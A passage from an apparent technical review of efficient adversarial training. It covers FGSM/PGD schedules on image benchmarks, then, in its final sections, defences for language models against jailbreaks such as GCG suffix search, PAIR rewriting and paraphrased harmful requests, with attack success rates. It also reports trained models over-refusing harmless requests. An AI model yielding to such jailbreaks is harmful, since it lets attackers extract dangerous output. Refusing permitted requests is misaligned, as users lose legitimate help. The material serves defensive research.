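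The CIFAR-10 results in Hou and colleagues' 2025 preprint do not support that figure. In three of these runs, the threshold shrinks during training, which makes early attacks cheaper and less exact:

| Threshold | Layer operations | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PGD) | 100% | 80.18% | 48.75% |
| Shrinks slowly | 28% | 85.25% | 43.66% |
| Shrinks faster | 44% | 82.33% | 47.45% |
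| Shrinks fastest of the three | 56% | 81.09% | 48.88% |
| Constant, 0.025 | 45% | 80.52% | 48.78% |

The run that used under 30% of the operations lost five points of robustness. Robustness matched the baseline at around half the operations. One constant threshold achieved this at 45%, so the schedule brought no clear benefit, although other constant thresholds gave erratic results. The saving in time is probably smaller than the saving in operations, because the backward pass through a reused layer still needs a full multiplication. The results do not include the natural comparison, a constant PGD attack with half as many steps.

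### The strongest methods at two and three passes

Pan lists AutoAttack results from the benchmark alongside a new method. All use ε = 8/255 and 100 epochs of training:

| Method | Approximate passes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free training | 1 | 44.3% | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| LIET | 2 | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% |
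| Pan's method | 3 | 50.5% | 27.2% | 20.5% |
| GradAlign | 6 (by time) | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| PGD with averaged weights | multi-step | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% |

LIET, a 2025 method, is the strongest choice on these datasets at about two passes. It aims to prevent collapse by removing information about the label, which recalls the label leaking of 2016. NuAT, which penalises differences between clean and adversarial outputs, scores 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100.

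Among methods that use about three passes, Pan's performs best. It trains on the clean label, adds two penalties for differences between clean and adversarial outputs, and keeps a running average of the weights. If validation accuracy under PGD-10 drops more than eight points below its best value, the method resets the weights to their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this reset, and none collapsed with it. A run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the best two-pass methods and about two for PGD.

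The lead over LIET is only about half a point on each dataset, and Pan helped create both LIET and the benchmark. Pan acknowledges that four successful runs are also compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. Averaging the weights matters much more than the choice between these two methods, since it raises PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% on CIFAR-10.

Pan's table omits SORA and PGD-2. SORA has better evidence on unfamiliar data because it used the same settings everywhere. PGD-2 is the simplest method that takes three passes, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it successfully at 8/255, so it is a necessary baseline for any three-pass method or schedule at that radius.

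## Cycling through clean, single-step and multi-step epochs

In 2021, Wang and colleagues proposed multi-stage optimization based adversarial training (MOAT), which rotates between clean, FGSM and PGD epochs. They compared it with PGD-2, and both methods average three passes per example. This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether, with the same amount of computation, training on a mixture of examples works better than using the same attack on every image.

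The method came from a small experiment with a perturbation radius of 8/255. FGSM training collapsed after 19 epochs on CIFAR-10, while training with PGD-2, PGD-4 or PGD-8 never did. Wang and colleagues reasoned that an occasional multi-step epoch might be enough to prevent the collapse, and that clean epochs, which need less computation, could offset the extra computation it requires.

### The three-epoch cycle

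Each epoch uses one kind of example, and the same three epochs repeat until training ends:

1. Blend random pairs of clean images with a technique called mixup, and train on the blends.
2. Attack every image with FGSM, using a random start and a step of 1.25ε.
3. Attack every image with PGD-K from a random start. The step size is ε/4 or ε/K, whichever is larger.

Mixup draws a number λ between 0 and 1 for each batch and combines both the images and their labels:

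$$\hat{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

With λ = 0.7, mixing a cat image and a dog image produces an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, with a label in the same proportions. Training on these mixed images usually improves accuracy on clean test images and adds almost no computation.

In the second version of the method, K rises during training. The 2-5-8 variant uses K = 2 in the multi-step epochs of the first third of the run, K = 5 in the second third and K = 8 in the last. Like Cai and colleagues in 2018, Wang and colleagues expected a more robust model to need stronger attacks, but gave each kind of example a whole epoch instead of mixing them in every batch.

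### What the cycle costs

By the counting rule, the average number of passes per example over a cycle is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + (K+1)}{3} = \frac{K+4}{3}$$

This gives two passes with K = 2, the same as FGSM training, and three with K = 5, the same as PGD-2. When K rises, the formula uses its average. The 2-5-8 variant averages 5, so it also takes three passes, and a 1-2-3 variant averages 2, so it takes two.

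The counts are slightly off for some run lengths. For example, a 60-epoch run of the 2-5-8 variant has six multi-step epochs with K = 2 and seven each with K = 5 and K = 8, which makes 183 passes per example instead of 180.

The measured times fit the formula closely. One pass through the training data took about a minute on the graphics card that Wang and colleagues used, so the training time in minutes nearly equals the number of passes. Their comparison at matched computation is therefore sound in that respect.

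### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Wang and colleagues trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with two learning-rate schedules. In the 200-epoch runs, the rate started at 0.2 and fell tenfold after epochs 60, 120 and 160. In the 60-epoch runs, it rose steadily for the first half and then fell again. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Passes per epoch | 200 epochs | Minutes | 60 epochs | Minutes |
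|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 2 | 86.12% / 0.00% | 402 | 78.58% / 0.00% | 123 |
| MOAT, K = 2 | 2 | 87.61% / 32.57% | 410 | 87.33% / 41.36% | 123 |
| MOAT, K = 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 87.63% / 32.72% | 413 | 87.38% / 42.37% | 123 |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 85.96% / 33.61% | 596 | 87.72% / 41.87% | 179 |
| MOAT, K = 5 | 3 | 86.81% / 35.53% | 603 | 86.23% / 43.71% | 182 |
| MOAT, K = 2, 5, 8 | 3 | 86.76% / 36.19% | 619 | 84.79% / 45.68% | 183 |
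| GradAlign | 5 (by time) | 82.78% / 31.63% | 974 | 85.63% / 42.25% | 293 |
| PGD-7 | 8 | 83.35% / 37.89% | 1,565 | 84.76% / 46.88% | 464 |

At three passes, the 2-5-8 variant is 2.6 points more robust than PGD-2 when trained for 200 epochs and 3.8 points more robust when trained for 60. Its clean accuracy is slightly higher than PGD-2's in the longer run but 2.9 points lower in the shorter one, so part of the robustness gain in the shorter run comes at the expense of clean accuracy. PGD-7 is still 1.2 to 1.7 points more robust than the 2-5-8 variant but takes two and a half times as long.

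GradAlign's gradient penalty made it slower than any version of the cycle. The 1-2-3 variant matched or exceeded GradAlign's robustness in less than half the time.

On CIFAR-100 the results are more favourable to the cycle:

| Training | 200 epochs | 60 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 57.97% / 14.42% | 62.14% / 20.40% |
| MOAT, K = 2, 5, 8 | 61.51% / 15.72% | 61.47% / 23.28% |
| GradAlign | 55.40% / 12.85% | 59.91% / 20.74% |
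| PGD-7 | 55.66% / 17.04% | 58.88% / 23.40% |

The method's strongest result comes from training the 2-5-8 variant for 60 epochs. It almost matches the accuracy of PGD-7 training under AutoAttack, has 2.6 points higher clean accuracy and takes 183 minutes instead of 468.

Raising K during training seems to help without adding computation. It improved AutoAttack accuracy in seven of the eight comparisons with a constant K equal to the schedule's average. The 2-5-8 variant beat K = 5 by 1.6 to 2.0 points in the 60-epoch runs, but by only about 0.7 in the 200-epoch runs. The learning rate may explain the difference. In the longer runs, it had already fallen to a hundredth of its initial value when the epochs with K = 8 began, so training on the strongest attacks could change the weights very little.

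### Training length matters more than the cycle

Every CIFAR-10 model that did not collapse was less robust when trained for 200 epochs instead of 60. AutoAttack accuracy was lower by 8.3 points with PGD-2, 9.0 with PGD-7, 9.5 with the 2-5-8 variant and 10.6 with GradAlign. These differences are two to four times as large as the cycle's advantage over PGD-2. A 60-epoch PGD-2 run that took 3 hours produced a more robust model than a 200-epoch PGD-7 run that took 26 hours.

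Robust overfitting is the likely cause, but the two sets of runs differ in both learning-rate schedule and length, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. PGD-7's 37.89% after 200 epochs is low even for an overfitted model, since Yu and colleagues measured 42.88% at the last epoch of constant PGD training with the same type of network. The 60-epoch results are therefore the better guide to how well the cycle can perform.

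Clean accuracy followed a different pattern. On CIFAR-100, the longer run lowered it by 4.2 points with PGD-2 and by 3.2 with PGD-7, but the 2-5-8 variant stayed at 61.5%. The same contrast appears on CIFAR-10. The clean epochs evidently protect against this loss, and mixup may help, since it also reduces ordinary overfitting.

### A weak version of PGD-2

The cycle's margin over PGD-2 depends on how well PGD-2 is set up. Wang and colleagues gave it a random start and two steps of ε/2, so the steps can change each pixel's perturbation by at most ε in total. A perturbation that starts at −ε can therefore reach only zero, even if both steps increase it. If the gradient's sign stays the same for both steps, only half the perturbations reach the limit, and the average perturbation in the direction that increases the loss is 0.75ε.

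Andriushchenko and Flammarion had already tested this setting in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. They trained each of three versions of PGD-2 five times on CIFAR-10, for 30 epochs, and attacked the models with 50 steps of PGD and 10 restarts:

| PGD-2 training | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|
| Random start, steps of ε/2 | 45.06% ± 0.44 |
| Random start, steps of ε | 48.07% ± 0.52 |
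| No random start, steps of ε/2 | 48.43% ± 0.40 |

Choosing a better version of PGD-2 raises robustness by 3.0 to 3.4 points without any extra passes, about as much as the cycle gained over PGD-2 on CIFAR-10. A well-tuned PGD-2 could therefore plausibly match the 2-5-8 variant, though the gain might be smaller over 60 epochs or under AutoAttack.

The two-pass comparison has a similar weakness. Both FGSM baselines, with and without a random start, collapsed, so the comparison doesn't show whether the cycle beats a working two-pass method. It does show that the cycle can train where they fail, which is an advantage in long runs. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) also reports collapses in a 200-epoch CIFAR-10 run, at around epoch 30 for plain FGSM and epoch 180 for the random-start version.

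But FGSM training doesn't need to run for that long. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained random-start FGSM for 30 epochs in each of five runs, none of which collapsed, and measured 42.80% accuracy under AutoAttack. The 1-2-3 variant reached 42.37% with twice as many passes, although its clean accuracy was three points higher. Stopping at the first drop in PGD accuracy, as Wong and colleagues had done, would also have given a more useful baseline than 0.00%.

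The comparison also lacks a PGD-7 run shortened to the cyclic schedule's training time, so the claim of similar robustness in 40% of the time is based on comparing a short run with a long one.

### What mixup contributes

Only the cyclic schedule included mixup. The FGSM and PGD baselines trained on attacked versions of unmixed images, so some of the difference could come from data augmentation rather than the order of the epochs.

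Wang and colleagues tested this in part by running the cycle with three kinds of clean epoch: plain images, mixup, and cutmix, which pastes a piece of one image into another. The version with plain images was the least robust under every type of attack on both datasets, while mixup and cutmix performed about equally well. Wang and colleagues report these results only in a chart, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

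Their explanation is that a model with better clean accuracy produces stronger adversarial examples for the next two epochs. An equally likely explanation is that augmentation reduced overfitting, in which case it might help PGD-2 too. Two further runs would distinguish these explanations: PGD-2 with an occasional mixup epoch replaced by ordinary images, and PGD-2 with mixup applied before the attack. If the cycle still outperformed both, more of that lead could be attributed to the rotation itself.

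### One run and an unknown checkpoint

Wang and colleagues do not mention repeated runs or report error ranges. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's five-run tests, the standard deviation for PGD-2 and PGD-10 was 0.4 to 0.8 points. The 2-5-8 variant's lead over PGD-2 is much larger than that. Smaller differences, such as the 0.15 points between two versions of the cycle, could easily be chance.

They also do not state which checkpoint they tested. It was probably the last one, because the scores are 0.00% and the best checkpoint of a collapsed FGSM run usually keeps some robustness. The choice of checkpoint matters because robust accuracy can swing during training. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes such swings early in ordinary adversarial training, and a schedule that changes its training examples every epoch could add more. Robustness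 would then depend on whether the last epoch was clean, single-step or multi-step.

The published algorithm ends a 60-epoch run with a multi-step epoch, since 60 epochs make 20 full cycles. But 200 is not divisible by three, so a 200-epoch run would end with a clean epoch and then an FGSM epoch, contrary to the text's statement that training always ends with a multi-step epoch. The effect is probably small because the learning rate is only 0.0002 by then, but if the model collapsed in the last epoch, no PGD epoch would follow to repair the damage.

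### Calling in PGD only when training collapses

A fixed cycle uses PGD in a third of its epochs, whether or not the model needs it. A year earlier, *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) had proposed a schedule that uses PGD only when FGSM training begins to fail.

They wanted to know why random-start FGSM collapses in some 30-epoch runs but not in others. When they measured robustness every ten batches instead of once per epoch, they saw a sudden drop in the successful run too. Robustness recovered within a few batches, so measurements at the end of each epoch did not show the drop. Catastrophic overfitting can therefore be temporary, at least when it has just begun.

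To test whether recovery is what matters, they removed the random start and trained with PGD for a few batches after every collapse. The model collapsed several times but regained its robustness each time. With the random start restored, collapses became much rarer. The resulting schedule works as follows:

1. Train with random-start FGSM.
2. Every 20 batches, measure accuracy under PGD on a random batch of validation images.
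3. If accuracy has fallen by more than 10 percentage points since the previous check, use PGD-10 for the next 20 batches.
4. Otherwise, continue with FGSM.

If a share p of the batches uses PGD-10, training takes an average of 2(1 − p) + 11p, or 2 + 9p, passes per batch. This is fewer than PGD-2 takes as long as p is under one ninth. The checks add about half a pass per batch if they use a ten-step attack and run once every 20 training batches.

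The trigger is somewhat crude. With 128 validation images and a true accuracy of 45%, chance alone would produce a drop of more than 10 points in about one check in twenty. These false alarms waste some computation but don't harm the model. A decline spread over several checks is a greater risk, because each drop may be too small to trigger the switch.

Li and colleagues wanted to run FGSM training for longer because short runs limit its robustness. They planned 100 epochs of random-start FGSM training for each of 25 random seeds, but every run collapsed before epoch 70. The runs that lasted beyond the first learning-rate cut at epoch 50 were already more robust than the usual 30-epoch runs. Adding PGD allowed training to continue past the point of collapse.

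These are their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over five runs:

| Training | Clean | PGD-50 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start, 30 epochs | 83.41% | 46.14% | 12 |
| FGSM with PGD on demand | 83.54% | 48.43% | 28 |
| FGSM with PGD on demand, then PGD | 83.18% | 53.09% | 41 |
| Constant PGD | 83.43% | 51.74% | 166 |

Using PGD only on demand scored 2.3 points higher than the short FGSM run, mainly because it allowed longer training. It scored 3.3 points lower than constant PGD but took a sixth of the time.

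To rule out gradient masking, Li and colleagues attacked a model in four ways immediately after it had recovered from a collapse. Its accuracy was 40.2% under PGD-10, 39.4% under PGD-50, 41.1% under a Carlini-Wagner attack, and 38.7% under AutoAttack's FAB component. The similar accuracies suggest that the recovered robustness is genuine, but Li and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack on any model.

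### Single-step training first, PGD last

The best result in the table comes from a two-phase schedule. The model trains for the first 70 epochs with FGSM at a radius of 4/255, with PGD on demand. It then switches to PGD at the full 8/255 shortly before the learning rate drops, and training stops at epoch 78. FGSM therefore replaces PGD for nine tenths of the run, compared with the first sixth in the 2019 experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues.

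If the final phase uses ten attack steps, the run takes 70 × 2 + 8 × 11 = 228 passes per example, plus the computation for the checks. Constant PGD-10 takes 858 passes per example over the same 78 epochs. The ratio of passes is close to the ratio of measured times, and the model trained with fewer passes is 1.35 points more robust.

The smaller early radius explains only part of the gain. When Li and colleagues also increased the radius from 4/255 to 8/255 for constant PGD, its robustness rose by only 0.4 points, to 52.14%. Robust overfitting does not explain the difference, because both methods used early stopping.

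The two-phase schedule also did well on a larger network and on other datasets:

| Network and dataset | Constant PGD | FGSM, then PGD | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 54.10% | 55.13% | 76% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-100 | 26.60% | 28.88% | 75% |
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | 21.62% | 21.82% | 72% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and rose by 1.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. These results are stronger evidence for concentrating passes late in training than anything in the 2021 study, because they come from repeated runs compared against an early-stopped baseline. They still need confirmation with AutoAttack.

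Wang and colleagues cite this work but do not include it among their baselines. Since both groups used the same type of network, the same radius, and PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, their published CIFAR-10 figures allow a rough comparison:

| Training | Source | Total passes | Clean | PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 60 | 84.32% | 45.10% |
| PGD-2, no random start | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 90 | 82.15% | 48.43% |
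| MOAT, K = 1, 2, 3 | Wang and colleagues | 121 | 87.38% | 44.47% |
| FGSM with PGD on demand | Li and colleagues | about 140 (by time) | 83.54% | 48.43% |
| MOAT, K = 2, 5, 8 | Wang and colleagues | 183 | 84.79% | 48.97% |
| FGSM on demand, then PGD | Li and colleagues | about 230 | 83.18% | 53.09% |
| PGD-10 | Andriushchenko and Flammarion | 330 | 81.88% | 50.04% |
| PGD-7 | Wang and colleagues | 480 | 84.76% | 48.95% |

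The groups' training code and stopping rules differ, so gaps of a point or two mean little. Using half the passes, a 30-epoch PGD-2 run comes within about half a point of the 2-5-8 variant's robustness. The cycle's clearest advantage is its clean accuracy, which is 2.6 points higher than that run's. For robustness alone, the two-phase schedule looks like a better use of a similar amount of compute.

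### Adjusting the number of steps every epoch

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, also let the model's state decide when to use more steps, but their signal does not depend on accuracy. They replace PGD with the Frank-Wolfe attack, which averages the current perturbation with the one FGSM would choose at that point:

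$$\delta_{k+1} = (1-\gamma_k)\,\delta_k + \gamma_k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_k, y)\big)$$

An average of two permitted perturbations is also permitted, so the attack needs no projection. Each pixel value moves by the full ε if the sign of its gradient never changes, and by less if the sign flips between steps. The size of the final perturbation therefore indicates how much the loss surface bends.

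They measure this with the distortion ratio, the perturbation's Euclidean length divided by the largest length possible. If a two-step attack gives its second step a weight of two thirds and a fifth of the signs flip, the unflipped values move by ε and the flipped ones by ε/3. The ratio is then √(0.8 + 0.2/9), or about 0.91. In a collapsed FGSM model, more than 30% of the signs flipped and the ratio fell sharply. The two-step attack revealed the collapse even though it fooled the model on only 16% of images.

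At the start of each epoch, the program measures the average ratio over a few batches. If the ratio is above a threshold, it halves the number of attack steps for the rest of the epoch. If not, it adds two steps, up to a maximum.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts fine-tuned ordinary pretrained networks for 30 epochs at 8/255:

| Training | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | Minutes | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Minutes |
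|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 | 44.12% | 15.3 | 21.99% | 15.3 |
| Adaptive steps | 45.09% | 16.9 | 21.64% | 15.1 |
| PGD-10 | 45.38% | 49.8 | 23.10% | 49.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the adaptive schedule recovered most of PGD-10's small advantage over PGD-2 for 10% more time. On CIFAR-100, it was slightly less robust than PGD-2 and took the same time. The adaptive schedule was also tested with 15 thresholds for the ratio, which gave it more chances at a good result than PGD-2 had. Adaptive steps may be more useful at 16/255, where PGD-2 fell 6 points behind PGD-10 on CIFAR-10.

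### Later comparisons

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of MOAT, and later work on fast training has mostly tried to improve the single-step attack. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) compares its method with eight fast baselines but not with MOAT. It tests both the best and the last checkpoint of each run, so including MOAT would have answered one of the open questions about the cycle.

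*Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), published the same year as MOAT, describes one of those eight baselines, a single-step method that learns where each attack should start. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 52.81% accuracy under PGD-10 in a third of the time taken by multi-step training, which reached 53.33%. PGD-10 is a weak test, but the method saves about as much time as the 2-5-8 variant and needs no clean or multi-step epochs.

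N-FGSM is even simpler, and *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) confirms that it needs no more computation than random-start FGSM. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it reached 47.8% accuracy under AutoAttack after 100 epochs, or 200 passes per example. The 2-5-8 variant reached 45.68% after 183 passes. Differences in training setup could explain some of that gap, but a user who wants a robust CIFAR-10 model with this much computation now has little reason to choose the cycle over a single-step method that does not collapse.

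## Staged and mixed attacks in large vision models and language models

Li and colleagues' two-phase schedule, which uses FGSM first and then PGD, saved about two hours per run on CIFAR-10. For a model with a billion parameters, a similar schedule can determine whether adversarial training fits within the compute budget.

### Two stages for large vision models

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvXL, a method that trains vision transformers in two stages. The long first stage shrinks each image to 112 × 112 pixels and attacks it with a single PGD step. The short second stage uses 224 × 224 pixels and three steps. The smaller image has a quarter as many patches, so a pass takes about a quarter of the computation.

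For ViT-B/16, a model with 87 million parameters, the first stage processes 256 million ImageNet images (200 epochs) and the second processes 38.4 million. Measured in passes on full-size images, the first stage takes 256 × 2 × ¼ = 128 million and the second takes 38.4 × 4 = 154 million, about 20% more. Wang and colleagues put the second stage at around 60% of the first stage's compute, which fits the number and size of the images but not the extra attack steps.

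They also varied the attack in each stage. The pass counts below follow from the image numbers above, although the paper elsewhere gives the second stage as 20 epochs, or 25.6 million images:

| First stage | Second stage | Full-size passes | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-1 | PGD-1 | 205 million | 75.0% | 50.6% |
| PGD-1 | PGD-2 | 243 million | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| PGD-1 | PGD-3 | 282 million | 73.0% | 52.5% |
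| PGD-2 | PGD-3 | 346 million | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| PGD-3 | PGD-3 | 410 million | 71.8% | 52.5% |

The staged run matches the robustness of constant PGD-3 with about a third fewer passes, and its clean accuracy is 1.2 points higher. This is good evidence that strong attacks are unnecessary in the first stage. It does not show that staging beats a constant attack that uses about the same number of passes, because the table has no constant PGD-2 run. Such a run would take 307 million passes, only 9% more than the staged run.

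The closest test to an equal-compute comparison extends the first stage and uses the second stage's compute for more small images and weak attacks. Wang and colleagues call the results significantly inferior but give no figures. The test also can't separate the effect of attack strength from that of image size, because the images stay small throughout. After the first stage alone, accuracy under PGD-20 is 39.3%. A second stage with full-size images and the same one-step attack raises it to 50.6%, and switching to three-step attacks adds only 1.9 points. Most of the second stage's benefit therefore comes from larger images and extra training.

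Smaller images also account for most of the computation saved in their largest run. They trained ViT-g/14, which has a billion parameters, on 5.12 billion samples from a web dataset at 84 × 84 pixels, using PGD-2. They then trained briefly at 224 and 336 pixels with PGD-3. They estimate that training at full resolution with strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. By the counting rule, using PGD-3 instead of PGD-2 on the small images would have added only about 30%.

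This model reached 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 71.0% under AutoAttack at ε = 4/255. The previous best model reached 78.9% and 59.6% using a twelfth of the compute. Much of the gain came from more data and larger models. Under similar two-stage schedules, accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 52.5% for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet to 68.2% for a larger transformer that also trained on the web data.

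An older form of staging begins with clean training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) starts from a model fully trained on clean images because adversarial training on ImageNet can fail completely. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a ConvNeXt-L trained this way reached 57.7% accuracy under AutoAttack after 128 million adversarial images, while another ConvNeXt-L without the clean start reached 58.5% after 384 million. But the two networks have different first layers, and the comparison does not include the compute used for clean training.

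Researchers now also use these models as parts of larger systems. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests AdvXL models as image encoders in language models that accept images.

### Why attacks on text cost more

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers reword or extend the requests to try to make the model comply.

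The gradient shows how to move an embedding to make a harmful answer more likely, but the new point rarely corresponds to a token. A discrete attack has to produce real text, so it tries many candidates and runs the model on each. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) identifies the computation this search requires as a limit on the efficiency of adversarial training. A continuous attack avoids the search by changing the embeddings directly, usually with PGD.

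*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation that discrete and continuous attacks need. Its discrete example is R2D2, an earlier training method that uses an attack called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to search for text to append to a request. Every step of that attack tests about 500 candidates, so each attack takes 2,565 forward runs of the model, plus 5 backward runs. A ten-step continuous attack takes ten of each, so the R2D2 attack needs 128.5 times as many runs in total.

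By the paper's count, a complete training run takes 165.6 million forward and backward passes for R2D2 and 234,000 for the continuous method, a ratio of about 700. The attack's lower computation explains only part of this difference, since R2D2 also trains on about ten times as many harmful examples. The 299-fold reduction that the paper highlights is for a variant of the continuous method that uses more computation.

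The gap in measured training time is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which introduces a combined method discussed below, lists 128 GPU-hours for R2D2, a figure from R2D2's developers, and about 13 for a new run of continuous training. Both runs used a seven-billion-parameter model and A100 graphics cards, but their software differed. A card can process many candidate texts at once, which may partly explain why the gap is smaller in time.

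### Continuous training with harmless data

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training. It minimises three terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)}\big[-\log f_\theta(v\mid u)\big]$$

Here x is a harmful request, y a fixed refusal and ŷ a harmful answer. The perturbation δ moves each token's embedding by at most ε, in whatever way makes ŷ most likely. The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, where u is the user's message and v is a good reply.

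The second term can keep falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and in early experiments it came to dominate training. Models then stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-offs for the first two terms, beyond which further decreases hardly affect training.

The ordinary conversations are the clean part of the mixture, but they serve a different purpose from the clean images that make up half of each batch in Kurakin and colleagues' method. Mądry and colleagues could drop clean images because the worst-case loss already covers them. Here, every attacked request is harmful, so the worst-case loss does not cover harmless requests, and a model could satisfy the first two terms perfectly by refusing everything.

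The mixture contains seven harmless examples for every harmful one. A harmful example takes about twelve passes (ten for the attack and two for the loss terms), while a harmless one takes a single pass. The average is about 2.4 passes per example, so the large share of harmless examples keeps training compute low and also keeps the model useful.

Xhonneux and colleagues also tested continuous adversarial preference optimisation, a variant that uses no harmless data. It trains the model to make the refusal more likely relative to the harmful answer. The objective measures this shift against the original model, which discourages large changes in behaviour.

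They attacked each model with 40 harmful requests, so one request changes a success rate by 2.5 points. Besides GCG, the tests included PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. MT-Bench grades conversational answers, here out of 10. The last column gives the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered, all phrased in the same style as the harmful ones:

| Model and training | GCG success | PAIR success | MT-Bench | Harmless answered |
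|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, original | 70.0% | 27.5% | 5.76 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, continuous | 5.0% | 15.0% | 4.64 | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, preference variant | 17.5% | 12.5% | 4.58 | 100% |
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 25.0% | 40.0% | 8.14 | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini, continuous | 5.0% | 40.0% | 7.39 | 65% |
| Phi-3-Mini, preference variant | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.53 | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90.0% | 6.74 | 100% |
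| Mistral-7B, continuous | 17.5% | 77.5% | 5.81 | 100% |

Training with continuous attacks gave strong protection against GCG, although the training included no GCG attacks. Protection against rewritten requests was much less reliable. Every trained model also gave worse conversational answers, and Phi-3-Mini refused about a third of the harmless requests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell by less than four points, so testing knowledge alone would not have revealed most of this damage.

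Training with the preference loss but no attack changed GCG's success rate by at most 2.5 points on either model tested, so the robustness comes from the attacks. A single attack step worked as well as ten on Gemma-2B, lowering GCG's success rate by 62.5 points compared with 52.5 for ten. One-step training lowered MMLU and two other multiple-choice scores slightly more than ten-step training did, but it takes about three passes per harmful example instead of twelve.

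If that result holds for other models and attacks, a schedule that rises from one step to ten would bring little improvement. The result comes from one model, one type of attack and 40 requests, and Xhonneux and colleagues did not try a staged run. They also did not compare weak and strong attacks at equal compute, for example by giving the one-step run four times as many updates.

### Mixing paraphrases with continuous attacks

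*MixAT* addresses the weakness against rewritten requests. Continuous attacks explore the embeddings around the original wording, while a paraphrase can have very different embeddings. The method therefore applies the continuous attack to paraphrases as well:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \{\,x' + \delta \;:\; x' \in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

For each harmful request x, another language model uses little compute to generate R(x), a set of persuasive paraphrases. For each batch, the program uses paraphrases with probability α = 0.5 and the original requests otherwise. Either way, it then runs a ten-step continuous attack. The loss has the same three parts as before, including the part for ordinary conversations.

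The comparison includes DualAT, a simpler mixture in which each harmful batch gets either paraphrases or a continuous attack, but never both. The main measure is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of seven tests succeeds, counting the request in its original wording as one of them. It resembles the worst-case accuracy that Cai and colleagues used for images. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, with harmless requests from a test of 250:

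| Training | GPU-hours | GCG success | Paraphrase success | Any success | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 85.0% | 87.5% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Continuous, 760 updates | 13.3 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Continuous, about 300 updates | about 5.3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 75.0% | 45.6% |
| Paraphrases only | 5.7 | 55.0% | 2.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| DualAT | no timing | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
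| MixAT | 8.0 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |

Each single attack leaves a large gap that the other closes. Continuous training does poorly against paraphrases, and paraphrase training does poorly against GCG.

No constant run uses exactly as much GPU time as MixAT, but the two continuous runs nearly settle the question. One takes less time than MixAT (estimated from the longer run) and the other takes two thirds more, and in both, at least one attack succeeds on about 70% of requests. A continuous run of eight GPU-hours would be very unlikely to lower that rate to 15%. The evidence against training on paraphrases alone is a little weaker because it doesn't include a longer run, though extra time would probably not close such a large gap in robustness to GCG.

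The difference is also larger than the variation between random seeds. Across three seeds for the attacks, the success rate ranged from 40% to 70% against a published continuous model and from 12.5% to 17.5% against MixAT. On 240 requests, without the compute-intensive GCG attack, the rates were 56.2% for the continuous model and 6.7% for MixAT.

The exact mixing proportion matters much less. Using paraphrases in only 10% of batches cut the success rate from 75.0% to 22.5%. When 30% to 100% of batches used paraphrases, the success rate varied from 5% to 20% with no clear trend. The default of half is reasonable, but the data do not show that it is the best.

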